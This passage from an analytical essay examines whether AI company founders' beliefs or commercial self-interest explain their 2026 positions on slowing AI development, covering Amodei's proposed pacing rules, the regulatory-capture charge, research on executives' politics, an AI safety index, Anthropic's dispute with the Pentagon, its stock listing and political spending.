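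A law could bind Meta, but the American government did not want one. When reporters in Ireland asked Trump about the slowdown on 13 September, he said that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen", but said the government could put up guardrails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Without government support, the companies also risked breaking the law by cooperating. Felstead had warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might forbid a coordinated pause.

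The administration later shifted its position slightly. According to Amodei, a White House accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and the United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Those measures could help people notice a disaster, but they don't limit how fast AI is developed.

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as fearmongering. He had anticipated a refusal, and wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. If American companies lead by eight months, for example, they can slow down by at most eight months in total, however many of them take part. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. To get that much time, the United States would have to extend its lead or persuade China to slow down too.

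Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China while negotiating with it. These aims may conflict. Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China would never accept a deal that kept it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Scott Singer thought Beijing might change its mind once Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models.

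Amodei compared his speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast. The comparison is reasonable as far as motives go, but satellites could help verify the missile treaties by counting silos, while Singer described the science of verifying what AI companies do as nascent. Nearly 1,400 employees of those companies had signed a statement asking for verification tools.

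Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accused Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI might escape human control while assuming that China's systems would obey China. The accusation is unfair, because Amodei had written that Chinese projects also risked losing control. Bauschard's question about what it means to lead is harder to answer. A country can be behind in language models and ahead in factories or drones, so nobody can say exactly how many months the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

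### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei had rejected much of this plan eight months earlier, in January 2026, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing" AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building powerful AI was too simple to suppress, and that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw room only for a slight slowdown, which would be possible if democracies denied those countries advanced chips. Anthropic had promised to hold back dangerous models whatever its rivals did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026.

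In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that independent testers examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He had previously supported only transparency rules because he thought detailed laws written too early would miss the real dangers. The hacking ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview had convinced him that the dangers had arrived. According to Parekh, the government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for about three weeks, starting days after the proposal.

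The power to block releases does not necessarily slow development, since a company can keep training models it is not allowed to sell. In September, Amodei went further and supported slowing development itself. In an essay on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic would, on its own, wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making later models more capable. He also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for every company.

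He also said that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In that time, staff moved to security work had helped fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had found that month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

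Amodei said he changed course because of this acceleration and the July incident. He had opposed a pause in 2023 because, he wrote, the models of that time were so weak that studying them for signs of danger would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

These reasons explain why he came to see a slowdown as more valuable, but they don't resolve his January objection that it would fail because other countries would carry on. The comparison with bacteria doesn't resolve it either, since AI models were already working as agents in January.

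He seems to have changed his mind on that objection less than the headlines suggested. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and tied the pace of AI development in democracies to their lead over China. But an extra year or two would be a substantial delay for someone who expects AI to cure most major diseases within a decade, so he did abandon part of his January view. He may also have had more hope of cooperation at home. More than 1,100 employees of AI labs had signed a letter in July asking for ways to pace development, and Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.

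Häggström, who had already criticised Bostrom for favouring speed, thought the result was pitiful. After the September essay, he compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control, in which case six waits of 14 days would total 84 days.

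Even Häggström's estimate may overstate the delay, because he assumed that no progress would happen during each wait, whereas researchers can continue with older models. Lifland's modelling suggests that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The longer wait that Amodei recommended for everyone would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland estimated that the six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research continued in the meantime. He still called the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thought it useful practice for longer ones.

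Häggström objects on moral grounds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Amodei would reply that if Anthropic stopped alone, others would build the same systems with less care. Häggström answers that a company should stop and also raise the alarm, and Buterin agrees. No company has tried this. If one with one of the best models gave up its income because it thought the work too dangerous, governments might take notice, or they might buy from OpenAI instead.

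Amodei believes every company should wait 60 days, but Anthropic will wait only 14 by itself. That gap is harder for him to defend. The Straits Times linked it to pressure from investors, who had bought shares in Anthropic that month.

### How well earlier beliefs predicted the answers

The founders' earlier statements and decisions suggest what each should have said in September:

| Founder | Earlier belief | Predicted answer | Actual answer |
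|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A careful lab should lead, because rivals will not stop | Stricter rules but no substantial slowdown | Slow down together |
| Altman | Nobody can stop AI, but a race could leave too little time for safety | Unclear | Slow down without stopping |
| Musk | AI could destroy humanity | Slow down | Slow down |
| Hassabis | AI is dangerous and needs independent oversight | Slow down under outside supervision | Slow down, but do not regulate yet |
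| Zuckerberg | Excessive caution is a greater risk than mistakes | Do not slow down | Do not slow down together |

Musk and Zuckerberg were the easiest to predict. Musk had called for a pause before, though his beliefs have been a better guide to what he says than to what he does. Zuckerberg's old preference for moving fast, however, gave no reason to expect that Meta would hold back an agent for several months, or that he would warn against a race to self-improving AI.

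Predicting founders' answers from their earlier beliefs fails most clearly for Amodei, because the prediction comes from what he had written that same year. For Hassabis, it fails on who should decide. In 2014 he would not sell DeepMind without a promise of independent oversight, but in 2026 he thought it was too early for governments to provide it. Altman's earlier beliefs could have justified either answer, so they predicted very little. Huang's answer fits techno-optimism, but it also fits his financial interest, because he sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. He had not set out a philosophy beforehand that could show which explanation is right.

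A founder's worldview does not settle their position on slowing down. Venkatesh Rao made an accelerationist argument for pacing, on the principle that slow AI is smooth and smooth AI is fast (Rao, 2026, *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*). People who fear AI also disagree about how far to slow down. Amodei, Lifland and Häggström all think AI could threaten humanity, but Amodei will have Anthropic wait 14 days, Lifland wants a pause while the United States negotiates with China, and Häggström wants Anthropic to stop whether or not anyone else does.

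## Belief or self-interest: weighing the evidence

In September 2026, most of the answers founders gave about slowing down also suited their businesses. Zuckerberg rejected a joint slowdown while Meta was trying to catch up. Amodei and Altman, whose companies were ahead, wanted an agreement that would also have held back the companies behind them.

### The case for self-interest

The rival explanation is that founders profess whatever suits their business, while market position, investors and the law determine how their firms behave. Founders need not be lying, because people easily believe what is profitable for them. Investors also prefer founders whose convictions look profitable, and a founder whose convictions cost too much goes bankrupt or sells the company. After a few years, the founders still in charge may be entirely sincere, but only because those with less profitable convictions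 are gone.

Much of the history fits the self-interest explanation. American internet firms built systems to handle complaints about copyright but not about defamation, because the law penalized them only for ignoring copyright complaints. OpenAI's founders wanted a pure non-profit until they needed billions of dollars for computers. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued that publishing AI models openly would make them safer, and added that Meta, unlike its rivals, did not make its money by selling access to models. A year later, when Meta was spending heavily to build superintelligence, he said it would have to be careful about what it published.

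Self-interest can be made to explain almost any position after the fact. If Amodei opposed safety laws, a sceptic would say he wanted to avoid the cost of obeying them. Since he supports them, the sceptic says he wants his rivals to bear the cost. For the explanation to be useful, sceptics have to specify in advance which choice would make the founder richer. They also have to account for beliefs that earn founders nothing, such as their near-unanimous defence of florists who raise prices on holidays.

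### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of this kind in October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

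A large AI company could benefit from a safety law, even one that makes nobody safer, because fixed costs are a greater burden on smaller rivals. Suppose the law requires tests and reports that cost any AI company $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei published a longer rebuttal a week after the accusation. He pointed out that California's new AI safety law, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from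 its main requirements. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups but a weaker one to the general charge, because the law also binds large rivals such as Meta and xAI. If Anthropic already does most of what a law requires, it has to change little to comply, while a less careful competitor has to change more.

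Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 on a podcast he co-hosts. Fortune (2026) reported that Gavin Baker, an investor, had said on the show that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker had heard this secondhand, and Amodei responded on X, where he rarely posts. Sacks can be suspected of self-interest just as Amodei can, since venture capitalists can profit from lighter rules.

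Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is a better way to judge the charge of self-interest than examining anyone's motives. The two companies were in much the same market position, so if being ahead were enough to make a company want regulation, OpenAI should have wanted it too. But OpenAI opposed California's first attempt at an AI safety law in 2024, and Brockman later helped finance the campaign against strict state rules. Safety laws may well help Anthropic against its rivals, but its market position alone doesn't explain why it supports them.

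### Executives' politics and company conduct

Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013), in *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, studied 249 American chief executives to find out how often personal beliefs affect what companies do. They measured each executive's politics by his or her political donations in the ten years before taking the job, so the job is unlikely to have produced the beliefs.

Companies with liberal chief executives improved more than those with conservative ones on ratings of social responsibility, which cover areas like the environment, the treatment of staff and product safety. The difference was larger when the chief executive had more power. Liberal executives also kept up their efforts when profits were poor, while conservatives tended to cut back. A summary in Social Science Space (2013) called the conservatives "fair weather supporters" of social responsibility.

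In a 2014 study that included founders' politics, Alberta Di Giuli and Leonard Kostovetsky estimated that Democratic-leaning companies spent $20 million a year more on social responsibility than Republican-leaning ones, or about 10% of net income. They found no sign that the companies recovered the money through higher sales, which makes the extra spending hard to explain by self-interest, at least on the part of shareholders.

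Later research makes the effect look less dependable. *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019) covered 751 American chief executives and 3,136 firm-years (one company in one year). Liberal executives' companies again did more good and less harm, but their efforts fell by 18% when the president shared the executives' politics, according to *How the White House affects corporate social responsibility* in Becker's Hospital Review. Executives who thought the government was now dealing with a problem could have done less without changing their beliefs, although they might also have been responding to what customers and staff expected.

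Employees' beliefs may matter more than the chief executive's. *Red, blue, and purple firms* (Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick, 2017) measured the politics of whole companies by their employees' donations. Employees' politics predicted advances in social responsibility, while the chief executive's own politics did not. This fits events at OpenAI in 2023, when pressure from staff helped decide who would run the company.

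Boards choose chief executives, which complicates all these studies. Directors also have political leanings, which *The Elephant (or Donkey) in the Boardroom* measured at companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares. If a liberal board appoints a liberal executive and wants more spent on social responsibility, a study could credit the executive with the board's decision. Chin and colleagues' finding about power makes it less likely that the board's preferences explain the whole effect, because a board that got its way would not need a powerful executive. But a board may also give more power to an executive it agrees with. Founders are a better test in one respect, since no board appointed them at the start, though investors chose which of them to fund.

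Social responsibility is also broader than safety. In 2015 Irena Hutton, Danling Jiang and Alok Kumar compared lawsuits against companies with different political cultures. They measured each company's culture by donations from its managers, its political committee and local residents. Republican companies faced more suits over civil rights, labour and the environment, while Democratic ones faced more over securities fraud and intellectual property. Each group seemed to neglect different harms, much as Douglas and Wildavsky would have expected.

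Research on injuries and faulty products supports financial explanations more than ideological ones. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found in 2016 that American workers suffered more injuries when their employers had more debt or less cash. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak found in 2015 that product recalls were more common at companies that paid their chief executives more in stock options. Options reward executives when the share price rises but don't punish them as severely when it falls. The link was weaker when the chief executive was the founder. That suggests pay changes founders' behaviour less than other executives', but it doesn't show that ideology is the reason, since founders usually own a lot of shares.

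### Grading the AI companies

The best recent comparison of AI companies' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Staff at the institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

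| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
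| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The institute is not neutral. It organised the 2023 pause letter that Musk signed, and it says the index is meant to create "reputational pressure" on companies (Future of Life Institute). One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The institute also has ties to companies it grades. Its co-founder Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, and Musk was an early donor, although his company still received a failing grade.

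These leanings affect the ranking less than one might expect. Leaving out existential safety and averaging the other five letter grades leaves the top four companies in the same places and xAI in seventh. Cooperation may matter more. Another indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and the four companies that didn't have the four lowest scores. Companies also control most of the evidence about themselves, so a secretive company could be safer than its grade indicates.

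The index's ranking appears to support the view that founders' beliefs matter. The founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had all warned about advanced AI, and their companies took the first three places. Mistral came last, and the index criticises its leaders for playing down extreme risks. But the top three also have far more money and staff than Mistral and face closer scrutiny, which could also explain why they ranked higher.

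Meta's and xAI's rankings are harder to explain by their founders' beliefs. Musk has feared AI for more than a decade and Zuckerberg has mostly dismissed such fears, so xAI should have ranked higher. In the previous edition xAI came fourth and Meta sixth, but by July xAI had fallen to seventh and Meta had risen to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. Neither founder is known to have changed his mind about the danger in those months.

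According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. Since these companies' founders disagree with one another, competition is a more likely cause than belief.

### Which dangers large companies admit

Few of the world's largest companies have a founder who writes about the future of AI, so they show roughly what firms do without one. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined public documents from 200 listed companies. Their sample comprised the 100 largest in the world and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people checked the results. The shares for the 100 largest companies were:

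| Risk | Share | Risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | Governance failure | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | Unequal performance between groups | 4% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | Loss of human agency | 4% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
| Lack of transparency | 19% | Inequality and unemployment | 3% |
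| Unreliable performance | 18% | Misalignment | 2% |
| False information | 16% | Risks from interacting AI systems | 1% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | Racing at the expense of safety | 0% |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 15% | Loss of a shared reality | 0% |
| Disinformation and influence | 12% | Concentration of power | 0% |
| Toxic content | 9% | Welfare of AI systems | 0% |

Almost a third of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, Saeri and colleagues put the share at 62%. Companies that acknowledge a risk also don't necessarily deal with it. Seventy-one of the top 100 described some precaution, but rarely in enough detail to show which risk it was for.

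Saeri and colleagues compared the number of companies that acknowledged each risk with 272 experts' judgements of its severity, and found no correlation. Among the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 mentioned discrimination and only two mentioned misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its designers' or users' goals.

This is roughly what the self-interest explanation predicts. Discrimination, fraud and breaches of privacy can already lead to lawsuits, but courts don't fine companies for joining an AI race. Companies may also be describing the problems they have met so far. The sample left out OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which were not publicly listed when the researchers drew it up in December 2025, so it can't show whether founders who fear misalignment run companies that disclose more about it. A bank paid for the research, and some companies in the sample help fund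 the researchers' institute, although Saeri and colleagues say none of them influenced the findings.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a stronger test because the company's stated beliefs conflicted with its financial interests. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

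In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Some of its reasons were practical. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. The company also said that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

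On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and stop anyone affiliated with the Pentagon from working with it, or use a wartime production law to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

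Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company also gained admirers, and Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, but Amodei could not have counted on that. He had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so he expected to lose the contract, and Hegseth had told him about the wider ban before he refused.

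The refusal was narrower than some of the praise for it suggested. Anthropic's limits existed only in writing, because the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the limits technically. The experts who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic over a reported link to a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children at a school in Minab during the American campaign against Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the system had been used, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a person had made the final decision.

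OpenAI is a useful comparison because it announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It said the agreement included safeguards, which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. If OpenAI was right about the safeguards, the companies differed less in their beliefs than in how they negotiated.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models and had continued to negotiate after calling Anthropic a threat.

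The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, declining to suspend it in April and upholding it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude created a national-security risk the law covered, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in November. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

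Both sides have a reasonable argument about who should decide. Anthropic told the appeals court that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, replied that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. His objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

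### The pressure of a stock listing

Anthropic soon faced a different pressure when it went public on 19 November 2026, selling about $81 billion of shares in the largest IPO on record. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day. At that price, Amodei's stake of about 2% would be worth around $35 billion, and he would still have $7 billion after giving away the 80% he has pledged.

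Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares, and a falling share price would make it harder to raise money and to keep staff whose pay includes shares. Anthropic also has to keep growing to meet its obligations. Fortune reported that the company's November filing disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

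Listed companies sometimes sacrifice safety to please investors. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found in 2017 that American workers had more injuries at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers close to the target appeared to increase workloads and cut spending.

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced Anthropic's 14-day wait. Investors had not stopped him from taking a precaution they might dislike, but it required little sacrifice, and two weeks is too short to learn how the stock market will affect the company.

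### Rival political spending

AI companies and their investors have also paid to elect politicians who share their views. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It began with more than $100 million from Andreessen's firm, the investor Ron Conway and Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Meta set up its own political groups with tens of millions more. Anthropic gave $20 million to the pro-safety side.

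The opponents of regulation had lost their advantage by October. Hashim and Irwin reported that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter, and that groups concerned with AI safety had become a major source of election money.

These donations are weak evidence of sincerity because each donor was paying for laws that could also make that donor richer. Conway has long supported Democrats and Andreessen backed Trump, so party politics can't explain why they funded the same group. Their shared interest in start-ups can explain it, but so can a shared belief in technology. Anthropic's donation is no better as evidence. By its own estimate, the company risked at least a hundred times the amount of that donation in its dispute with the Pentagon.

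### Applying the four tests

On the tests of timing, cost, comparison and survival, the cases with enough evidence to judge come out like this:

| Case | Came first | Cost something | Set it apart | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two military limits | Pass | Pass | Probably | Pass so far |
| Anthropic's support for safety laws | Pass | Undecided | Pass | Pass so far |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause alone | Pass | Undecided | Fail | Fail |
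| DeepMind's ban on military work | Pass | Pass | Undecided | Fail |
| Musk's fear of AI, at xAI | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Andreessen's opposition to AI rules | Undecided | Fail | Undecided | Undecided |

Anthropic's limits on military use are the best evidence of belief rather than self-interest. The company had them in its terms before the Pentagon objected and kept them after losing federal customers. It remains unclear whether OpenAI obtained similar protection by other means.

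Amodei's concern about AI also predates Anthropic. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda, in 2016, five years before he helped found the company. Anthropic gave its $20 million four months after Sacks's attack, when it had good reason to placate the White House. But it is not yet clear whether the laws it supports would cost it more than they would cost its rivals, and that is the most important question in judging the accusation of regulatory capture.

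DeepMind's founders turned down a higher offer to secure a ban on military use of their technology. The ban did not last, but their choice is better evidence of conviction than anything Musk did at xAI. Andreessen was already an investor when he published his manifesto, and his beliefs and interests have favored the same positions throughout, so there is no way to tell which motivates him until they conflict.

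Anthropic kept its military limits but dropped its pledge to pause, although the same founders made both commitments and controlled the company throughout. The most likely reason is that a pause would have harmed the company more. Anthropic lost customers by refusing the Pentagon but could keep building better models, whereas a pause would have let its competitors overtake it.
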